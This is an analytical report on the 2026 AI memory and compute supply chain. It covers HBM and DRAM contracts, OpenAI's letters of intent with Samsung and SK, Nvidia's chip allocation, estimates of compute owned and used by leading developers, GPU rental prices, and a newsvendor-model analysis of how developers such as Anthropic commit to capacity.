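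### Memory under contract and memory that is "sold out"

Memory makers often say their output is sold out, which can mean several things. SK hynix said in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to 董, it counted demand it was still discussing with customers as well as the volume already under contract. The company considered those customers very likely to buy because they had specific purchasing plans.

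Long-term contracts cover a little over half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, so up to half of the memory the company calls sold out in those years may not be under long-term contract.

박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, reports that SK hynix plans to hold the contracted share of its capacity at about the same level and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. This requires that the rest not already be promised to customers, so "effectively sold out" is best understood as a forecast of demand.

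The statements about HBM for 2027 are firmer. Samsung said it had agreed on prices for all of that year's supply and that customers were still asking for more. SK hynix had settled both volume and price with its main customers, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026). The company expects the new prices to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

Five-year contracts haven't replaced these annual talks as the way to set HBM prices. A chip designer can reserve a volume of HBM long-term and still negotiate the price of each new generation.

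### OpenAI's letters of intent

Cloud companies have traditionally bought the memory that AI developers use. In July 2026, Samsung said that developers were increasingly asking it for memory directly, because their cloud suppliers couldn't get enough to expand. OpenAI had started doing this a year earlier.

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, for its Stargate data center project. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president and the heads of both companies in Seoul. The plans also included building data centers in South Korea and studying floating data centers.

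Reuters reported that OpenAI expected its memory needs to rise to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Bloomberg estimated that this could be about 40% of the world's DRAM output, and Korean newspapers put it at more than twice the world's HBM capacity. 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国会见三星SK高管 为星际之门锁定HBM产能* (2026) cites all three figures.

Bloomberg's estimate implies a world total of about 2.25 million wafers a month. The three largest memory makers have roughly 1.7 million, so OpenAI's target would take more than half of their current capacity. The target also roughly equals the combined capacity that Samsung (at P5), SK hynix (at Yongin) and CXMT plan to add.

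The target looks too high to be a purchasing plan for Stargate alone. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt of data center capacity needs 170,000 DRAM wafers. At that rate, 900,000 wafers a month would supply about 64 gigawatts of new data centers every year, while Stargate was planned at 10 gigawatts in total. OpenAI may have wanted memory for other projects, but it also had a reason to name a high figure to secure supply ahead of other buyers.

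The letters didn't oblige OpenAI to buy the memory or the Korean companies to supply it. OpenAI isn't known to have paid a deposit or accepted a floor price. It could therefore abandon the target at little cost, unlike a Micron customer with a take-or-pay contract.

#### Whether the letters caused the price rise

Memory prices rose sharply after the letters, and people in the industry disagree about how much the two are connected.

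The steep rise in DDR5 prices followed the letters, which supports a connection. A computer maker who believed that OpenAI had claimed 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early and to order more than it needed. Investors also thought the news mattered. According to 凤凰网, SK hynix's shares rose as much as 12% on the day and Samsung's rose 5%, adding more than $30 billion to the companies' combined value.

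But the letters didn't take any memory off the market. HBM was already scarce in early 2025. In September 2025, before Altman's visit, the trade press reported that Micron had paused its price quotes to prepare an increase. The largest price jumps came later, in the first half of 2026. If a false alarm had caused the rise, prices should have weakened when OpenAI's huge orders failed to appear.

Real purchases explain the later increases better. In June 2026, Micron expected data centers to receive more than twice as much DRAM and NAND that year as in 2024, but expected total DRAM shipments to grow by only 20–25% in 2026.

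The letters probably made some buyers nervous enough to order earlier, which would have made the first price increases steeper. They are unlikely to be the main cause of a shortage that was still getting worse a year later. Records of when other buyers placed their orders would be much better evidence, but companies keep them confidential.

#### Altman's return to Seoul

Altman returned to South Korea on October 30, 2026 for an overnight visit, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026). He had postponed a trip planned for June. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July.

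On October 31, Altman met about 50 executives from Samsung companies in Yongin. Samsung presented the meeting as a seminar on how AI could change its business, part of a series for its leaders, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). Industry sources said he also met SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, that day. SK hynix told CNBC it couldn't confirm the meeting.

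TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* points out that neither company announced a new memory deal. Jie writes that Altman arrived needing to secure enough memory and raise the billions of dollars OpenAI needs for its expansion. The two problems are related because memory makers now want deposits and give priority to customers who can guarantee their purchases.

Samsung and SK hynix together hold nearly 80% of the world's HBM market. 凤凰网 presents the visit as an attempt to secure all of that supply, but nothing the companies announced suggests that OpenAI has a claim on all of it.

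OpenAI may still have an undisclosed contract. Samsung didn't name the five AI-related customers it was close to signing in July, and its number of signed contracts has since doubled. But if OpenAI has no contract for 2027, it will be hard to get one, because Samsung has sold all its HBM for that year and SK hynix has settled its volumes with its main customers. OpenAI would then have to rely on companies that already have memory, such as chip designers and cloud providers.

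### The July 2026 announcements

South Korean companies announced agreements worth a combined $950 billion in July 2026, the same month their government led an AI summit in San Francisco. The announcements included one by SK hynix and Nvidia and another by Samsung and Broadcom, a US company that helps Google and others design AI chips.

The $950 billion total is not a sum of signed orders. Over a fifth of it is a plan by Samsung and Broadcom to pursue "strategic cooperation" worth more than $200 billion through 2030, according to Money Today. The plan covers chips that Samsung would manufacture for Broadcom as well as memory, so only part of it should be counted as memory sales. On July 30, Samsung said it was still in talks with Broadcom about various manufacturing projects.

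The buyers in these two deals, Nvidia and Broadcom, design AI chips. Nvidia sells the memory to its customers as part of its chips, and much of the memory Broadcom buys would presumably end up with its customers too. Neither deal gives an AI developer a direct claim on memory.

For the Nvidia deal, too, the announced value alone doesn't show how much Nvidia must buy. Working that out would require the kinds of details Micron gave investors about its own contracts, such as minimum volumes, a floor price and the penalty for canceling.

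Samsung and SK hynix could plausibly deliver the $950 billion total over several years if prices stayed high. Their combined memory revenue was about 245 trillion won, or roughly $180 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $950 billion equals a little more than five quarters of sales. But Micron's $100 billion is better evidence of future sales than the Korean figure, because it counts only what customers must pay.

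### Customers' money and new factories

Epoch AI noted that some buyers had reportedly gone beyond signing contracts and offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix. Such a deal could give a customer first claim on everything a line produces, while a deposit only supports a claim to a fixed volume.

Deposits already help pay for factories. Micron said it can spend its customers' deposits freely. It expects $18 billion, equal to about two-thirds of the $27 billion it plans to invest in fiscal 2026. Micron has to return the money later, so the deposits work like loans. Samsung's cash rose by 48 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, which Money Today attributes partly to advance payments.

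But the memory makers are no longer short of money. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter, more than the 54.3 trillion won its board approved in August for two new factories. Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won in the same quarter and plans to invest 76.8 trillion won over the whole year.

Customers' money therefore matters mostly because it shifts risk from memory makers to their customers. If demand collapses, a memory maker loses less on a production line that customers have paid for. This could persuade a cautious company to order tools it would otherwise delay. Customers' money wouldn't add much memory supply before 2028, however, because it can't greatly speed up cleanroom construction.

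A memory maker also has reasons to refuse. It would find it harder to move a dedicated line from HBM to DDR5 when prices change, as SK hynix did in 2026. It would also depend more on a single customer. Samsung said in July that it avoids relying too heavily on any one buyer, including in its long-term contracts. Micron keeps its share of the HBM market close to its share of all DRAM so that it can supply car, phone and computer makers too.

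SK hynix argues that contracts make a glut unlikely, since it expands only to meet demand that customers have confirmed. This is partly convincing, because deposits discourage customers from exaggerating their needs. But contracts cover only about half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, and the company can't know whether its customers have forecast their own sales correctly. If several have overestimated the demand for AI, their contracts will have encouraged memory makers to build too much.

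## Who owns AI computing capacity and who uses it

A contract for memory doesn't help an AI developer until someone builds the memory into chips and lets the developer run them. Most HBM passes through chip designers and cloud companies before developers can use it. In a shortage, the seller at each step chooses which customers to supply first, so a developer's capacity depends partly on companies it never deals with.

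### Who gets served first

Memory makers favor customers who commit for several years and pay deposits. Nvidia used most of the world's HBM in 2025, so its choice of customers matters more than any other chip designer's. Nvidia's claim on processor dies is less formal. Jensen Huang, chief executive until Nvidia announced his resignation in November 2026, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April that Nvidia and TSMC had worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract.

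Huang had told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to "allocate fairly" and to avoid "allocating unnecessarily", as Fortune (2024) reported. In the 2026 interview, he said Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers. Customers then have to place purchase orders, which Nvidia fills in the sequence they arrive. It may serve someone else first if a customer's data center isn't ready or lacks other components. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to the price it has quoted, even if demand jumps.

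These rules favor large companies, even though size is not a criterion, because large companies can afford to order early and prepare buildings before the chips arrive. Under the readiness rule, a buyer that lacks electricity can also lose its place in the queue.

Even if Nvidia holds its prices below what buyers would pay, cloud companies can still profit from scarcity by buying chips at Nvidia's price and renting them out at the market rate. Small users, who mostly rent, then pay the higher price.

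Outsiders can't check Huang's account against Nvidia's order book. Dylan Patel gives a different account in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, arguing that Huang was financing neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to create a "multipolar world". Huang denied dividing up scarce chips for this purpose, but he also said that the neocloud CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's help. Both statements can be true if Nvidia provides money that neoclouds need to place orders but doesn't move them up the queue. Nvidia has a reason to want more buyers, since two of its largest customers, Google and Amazon, design competing chips.

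Cloud companies have to divide their computing capacity between their own projects and paying customers. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025, and the company expected the share to be just over half in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Neoclouds may mainly serve large customers rather than small ones. Two customers provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI infers that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer provided more than 10%.

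When chips are scarce, AI developers have to ration them among their own teams. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described this as "pain and suffering", according to Fortune (2026). The magazine found in April that even Nvidia's own researchers were short of chips.

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of these came from Google's own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total.

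Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold and divides them among the buyers. It assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said several times that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. The researchers split this revenue using analysts' estimates and checked the result against each company's investment spending. For 2025, they arrived at these approximate shares of Nvidia's data center revenue:

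| Buyer | Share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% |
| Meta | 13% |
| Amazon | 9% |
| Google | 9% |
| Oracle | 7–8% |

For example, the check led the researchers to raise Meta's share above the roughly 11% that analysts' estimates for 2024 implied. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's investment spending than the year before, which seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI work.

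The five companies have a larger share of all AI compute than of Nvidia's sales, mainly because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to these five. If that continues, ownership could become less concentrated, although the five could offset this by adding more of their own chips.

The rise in the five companies' share is more certain than its exact level. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The data leave out smuggled chips and the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves. Epoch AI also has no complete breakdown of the smaller owners.

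*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it covered was in the United States and 15% was in China. Users in other countries can rent many of these machines through the cloud, so a machine's location doesn't show who benefits from it.

### How much the leading developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought his earlier company xAI.

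| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure for electric power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
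| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its data centers |

OpenAI and DeepMind could be in either order. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, in Epoch AI's judgment, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI said its data centers used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The researchers used these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, assuming that its fleet had roughly the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales at the time. By this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, while its power use grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

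An independent estimate based on spending gives nearly the same total. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough at market rental prices to pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure includes power for cooling and other building systems. If it does, the total would be just over 1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance.

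#### Anthropic

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure given by its rival OpenAI. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and that OpenAI had a lasting advantage in compute (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity.

Anthropic's reported spending suggests an even lower number, around 730,000 H100-equivalents. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, although according to the memo it had 74% as much power. But spending may understate its capacity because Anthropic uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which cost less to rent than Nvidia's, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

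Physical evidence supports the higher estimate. Epoch AI calculates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with the equivalent of another 200,000, and it rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of over a million is plausible.

#### Google DeepMind and Meta

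For DeepMind, the researchers estimated what share of Google's chips it could use:

DeepMind's compute = Google's chips × share in operation × DeepMind's share

One estimate puts DeepMind's use at about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, or 46% of Google's running capacity. Google was estimated to have 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which 69% were assumed to be running. Half of that running capacity was assumed to serve Google's cloud business, and DeepMind's models used an estimated 35% of that half. DeepMind also used an estimated 57% of the half that Google kept for itself.

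The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, so the range is wide. Google's finances are a weak check on them. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget item that mostly covers shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. DeepMind's research could therefore have used about as much compute as OpenAI's, especially since TPUs cost Google less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's chips.

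By a similar calculation, about 74% of Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents were running, and its AI lab used roughly half of those. Meta used the rest to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. It may also have rented some capacity by then, which Epoch AI estimates at about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

#### What has changed in 2026

The December 2025 figures are out of date. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Outside forecasts projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

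Capacity can also move quickly between developers. In 2026, SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after having trouble connecting it to its other sites (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But rented access can be short-lived. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027 (凤凰网, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026).

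### Why the leading developers use less than half

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of these were running. If chips start operating three months after they are sold, about 16 million were in use, and the five developers had 38% of them.

If the delay were six months, only about 12 million would have been in use. That would raise the developers' share, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running for their own labs. At the low end of Epoch AI's assumptions for those two companies, the five developers would have had about 5.6 million, or 47%.

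The total also depends on whether it includes the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may have been up to a quarter as much as OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would raise the share to 41% with the three-month delay and about 51% with the six-month delay. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though the least favorable assumptions put their share slightly above half.

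Ownership and use of AI compute differ mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while the hyperscalers have many other uses for their chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind probably used only about a tenth of the compute in operation, slightly less than OpenAI, which owned almost none.

The rest is harder to account for. Epoch AI suggests it went to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and models for video, biology and robotics. Recommendation systems may have used much of it, because Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising.

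### How quickly the largest developers could take the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the running compute at the end of 2025, if chips took three months to install. Their share grows whenever their compute grows faster than the world's. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. They then grow a third faster than the whole:

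share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

After 2.5 years, they have 41%, and after five years, 84%. They would reach 100% after about 5.6 years, so the trend has to stop before then.

The result depends heavily on both growth rates. The table compares Epoch AI's example with two variations.

| Time | Developers 4×, world 3× a year | Developers 3.5×, world 3× | Developers 4×, world 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
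| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5 years | 41% | 29% | 65% |
| 5 years | 84% | 43% | Over 100%, so impossible |

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But OpenAI's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power use will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. As chips improve, its compute would grow faster than its power use, but perhaps still less than fourfold a year.

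The memory shortage makes it harder for the world total to keep tripling. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by only 50–60% in 2027. At that rate, the number of H100-equivalents sold that year could triple only if chips provided about twice as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. If the world total grows more slowly and the largest developers can still outbid others, their share rises faster, as in the last column. But their own growth would probably slow too, because they depend on the same chips.

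Developers may also struggle to get computing capacity because cloud companies have already contracted much of it to other customers for years ahead. A developer may have to wait or pay one of those customers to give up its share.

Once the largest developers have most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Progress would continue even if spending stayed constant, because developers would still add chips every year and could train new models with the compute they have.

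### Prices and access for smaller users

Smaller developers and universities often rent chips for hours or months, so a shortage quickly raises their costs. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. A SemiAnalysis survey in August 2025 found a price of $1.30 an hour, which Epoch AI links to three-year contracts.

Prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. In October, the neocloud Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% (Scott, 2026).

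The price users pay for computing capacity depends on how they buy it. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 64 chips for 30 days would cost a university group about $126,000 at the transaction price and $163,000 at the advertised price. A three-year contract could be cheaper per hour, but it would make little sense for a one-month project.

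#### The fall in prices in November

Newer chips became cheaper to rent in November 2026. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) cites data from the price index company Ornn showing that the B300's rental price had fallen 24% from its mid-October peak, to $10.87 an hour. The B200's price was down 8.8% from its peak, to $9.07, and the H200's was down 16%, to $6.53.

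SpaceX also cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis report described in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The new prices are close to what Anthropic and Google pay for large numbers of chips. Small customers had therefore been paying roughly 25–55% more per chip than the largest ones, and this premium has mostly disappeared at SpaceX.

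Small users can also benefit when large developers give up older chips. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which has begun offering them to others for about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price. But the chips won't be available until early 2027.

These price cuts are weak evidence that the shortage is ending. SpaceX rents mainly on short contracts and expects many new chips in 2027, so it has more reason than most owners to rent out its existing chips quickly. In the week to November 28, rental prices fell again for the B300 but rose for the B200, H100 and H200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

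Musk said that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper to rent, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in making demand look strong. But if he's right, small users will find it easier to run models and do modest experiments, while a new company will find it harder to get the large cluster it needs to train a leading model.

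#### Chips in published research

Mentions of AI chips in research papers give a rough idea of the computing capacity available to academics and other scientists who publish their work. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts these mentions in open research. Based on papers up to June 1, it projects about 49,300 mentions in 2026, 10.7% more than in 2025 and just above the 2024 peak.

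The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so published research has probably not kept pace. But counting mentions of chips in papers can't show this directly, because a paper that used eight chips can add as much to the count as one that used 8,000. Companies may also have become more secretive about their hardware, which would lower the count even if researchers had all the chips they needed.

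## How AI developers decide how much capacity to commit to

AI developers have to reserve computing capacity long before they know how much their customers will want. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to the prospectus it published in October 2026 before its initial public offering. Its chip leases last five years and some of its power and building contracts last 20, as Global Data Center Hub reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Those contracts will outlast many generations of models and several generations of chips.

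At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, but only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

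### The newsvendor model

Economists study this kind of decision with the newsvendor model, which takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to choose in the morning how many papers to buy. Too few papers mean lost sales, and leftover papers are nearly worthless by evening. The best order depends on what each mistake costs:

best percentile of forecast demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

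Suppose a unit of capacity costs 10 a year, earns 30 if customers use it and resells for 4 if they don't. Each missing unit costs the developer 20 in lost profit, and each surplus unit costs 6. Another unit is worth adding as long as 20 times the chance of needing it exceeds 6 times the chance of not needing it. The two are equal when the chance of not needing it is 20/26, so the developer should buy enough for about the 77th percentile of demand and expect spare capacity about three times out of four.

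If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, the 77th percentile is 127 units. Buying 127 units earns an average profit of 1,769, compared with 1,675 for buying 100, the average demand. But if demand turns out to be only 50, buying 127 earns 538, while buying 100 would have earned 700.

In a shortage, other companies pay more for spare capacity. If the resale price rises to 10, a surplus costs nothing and the formula gives 100%, so the developer should take all the capacity on offer. Above 10, the developer makes money even on units it doesn't use. Some prices in 2026 were that high. In mid-October, an H100 rented for about twice what Dylan Patel estimated it costs to own and run.

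### What the model leaves out

A developer is most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI is lower than the whole industry expected, and its competitors will then be trying to rent out their chips too. It should therefore plan with the resale price it expects in a slump, not the current one. If every buyer responds to today's high prices by committing to all the capacity it can get, the new capacity will eventually bring those prices down.

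The basic example also covers only one year. A developer can often fix a shortage sooner than it can get out of a contract, which makes a surplus more expensive by comparison. The table adds this difference in duration to the example, assuming a surplus lasts for the whole contract.

| Version of the example | Shortage cost | Surplus cost | Best percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, resale at 4 | 20 | 6 | 77th |
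| One year, resale at 10 | 20 | 0 | All that is on offer |
| One year, no resale | 20 | 10 | 67th |
| Five-year contract, resale at 4, shortage lasts one year | 20 | 30 | 40th |
| Five-year contract, no resale, shortage lasts one year | 20 | 50 | 29th |
| Five-year contract, resale at 4, shortage lasts three years | 60 | 30 | 67th |

Longer contracts are a reason to commit to less capacity. But when chips are so scarce that a developer would have to wait years for additional ones, it should commit to more capacity, as the last row shows.

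In the model, every surplus unit also costs the developer the same amount, but in practice a large enough surplus can bankrupt it. Its owners would then also lose the profits from the capacity it uses. The possibility of bankruptcy can also encourage risk-taking, because owners can't lose more than they invested, and lenders and suppliers bear the remaining losses. How much capacity a developer can commit to therefore depends partly on how much risk lenders and suppliers will accept.

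### Anthropic's low forecast and what it cost

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it.

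The formula gives the 10th percentile only if a surplus costs nine times as much as a shortage. In the example, a surplus would have to cost 180 per unit, or 18 years of payments. Fear of bankruptcy explains such a low target better than ordinary losses on unused chips do.

Demand then grew much faster than in the low scenario. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The growth surprised the company, which rushed to sign cloud deals, as The Information reported in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past.

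Buying late was expensive for Anthropic, which spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss equals about 11% of the short-term bill, so a modest premium over long-term prices could account for it. This doesn't prove that the cautious plan was a mistake, because a company that plans for the 10th percentile should expect to run short nine times out of ten.

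Anthropic has since committed to far more. On November 10, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. (Press reports give many lower totals because they count different dates and types of contract. For example, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers six partners and an earlier draft of the prospectus.)

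Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the first 12 months. Compute cost the company 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that ratio, it would need roughly $129 billion of revenue over the 12 months, which requires growth of about 27% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so the company could keep the ratio even if growth slowed by almost half.

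OpenAI has planned more boldly by this measure. The $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was about twice its annualized revenue in February. Anthropic similarly spent 160% of its revenue on compute in 2025.

### Renting from several suppliers

Developers can reduce the risk of running short of computing capacity by renting from many companies. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April 2026, it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added the neocloud CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. It then rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

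The cloud companies also compete with the developers they supply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A developer with several suppliers can replace one more easily, but in a general shortage they may all have little capacity to spare.

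Contracts that either side can end are another protection. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a 90-day exit clause for both companies, according to InterCapital. Leaving on three months' notice would cost $3.75 billion, compared with up to $45 billion for the full term. In newsvendor terms, the clause makes a surplus much cheaper. But SpaceX can leave too, and has the most reason to when chips are scarce and Anthropic needs them most. By October, further deals had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

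#### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It says the software that assigns work to them took years of significant investment. Being able to use all four lets it rent whichever chips are cheapest or available, and fill a building it leases today with whichever chips it can get when the building is finished.

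Using several kinds of chip protects a developer if one chip designer has production problems or favors other customers. It offers less protection against a memory shortage, because all four chip families use HBM from the same three memory makers.

### Designing chips and buying parts directly

A developer that designs its own chip can tailor it to its models and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeno, in June 2026. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom for inference, and TSMC will manufacture it, according to KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*.

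Samsung's role in OpenAI's later chips is unclear. On September 9, the head of OpenAI Korea mentioned "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. The next day, OpenAI said the remark referred to the existing relationship and that it had nothing new to announce. Samsung wouldn't confirm anything about customers. These statements are weak evidence that Samsung will manufacture an OpenAI chip.

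Google has designed TPUs for much longer and can spread the cost over its own services, its cloud customers and, soon, buyers outside its data centers. In April 2026, Google said it planned to sell TPUs directly to customers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. It also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, as Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

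A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own still draws on the same limited supply of memory and advanced wafers. It also gives up the benefit of Nvidia's large claims on that supply, so it or its design partner has to secure a share.

#### Buying or leasing chips

Anthropic has begun to buy and lease chips without going through a cloud company. It agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Through a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in data centers that other companies run for it. The largest lease covers TPUs and costs $125.2 billion over five years.

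Under this program, Anthropic commits to the building first and the chips later, which postpones most of the cost. Epoch AI found $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of data centers built for Anthropic and $34.5 billion for just over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, or about three times as much debt per gigawatt for the chips as for the buildings.

Postponing chip purchases is a low-cost way for a developer to limit its risk when it can buy chips quickly. During a memory shortage, a developer that waits may have a finished building but no chips to install in it.

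#### Buying memory

Memory is the hardest part to buy directly, because a developer can't use it without chips or servers to put it in. OpenAI's nonbinding letters of intent with Samsung and SK are the best-known attempt to do so. Anthropic has no known similar deal. Google is in a stronger position because it needs memory for its own chips and servers, and it reportedly has a long-term contract with Samsung.

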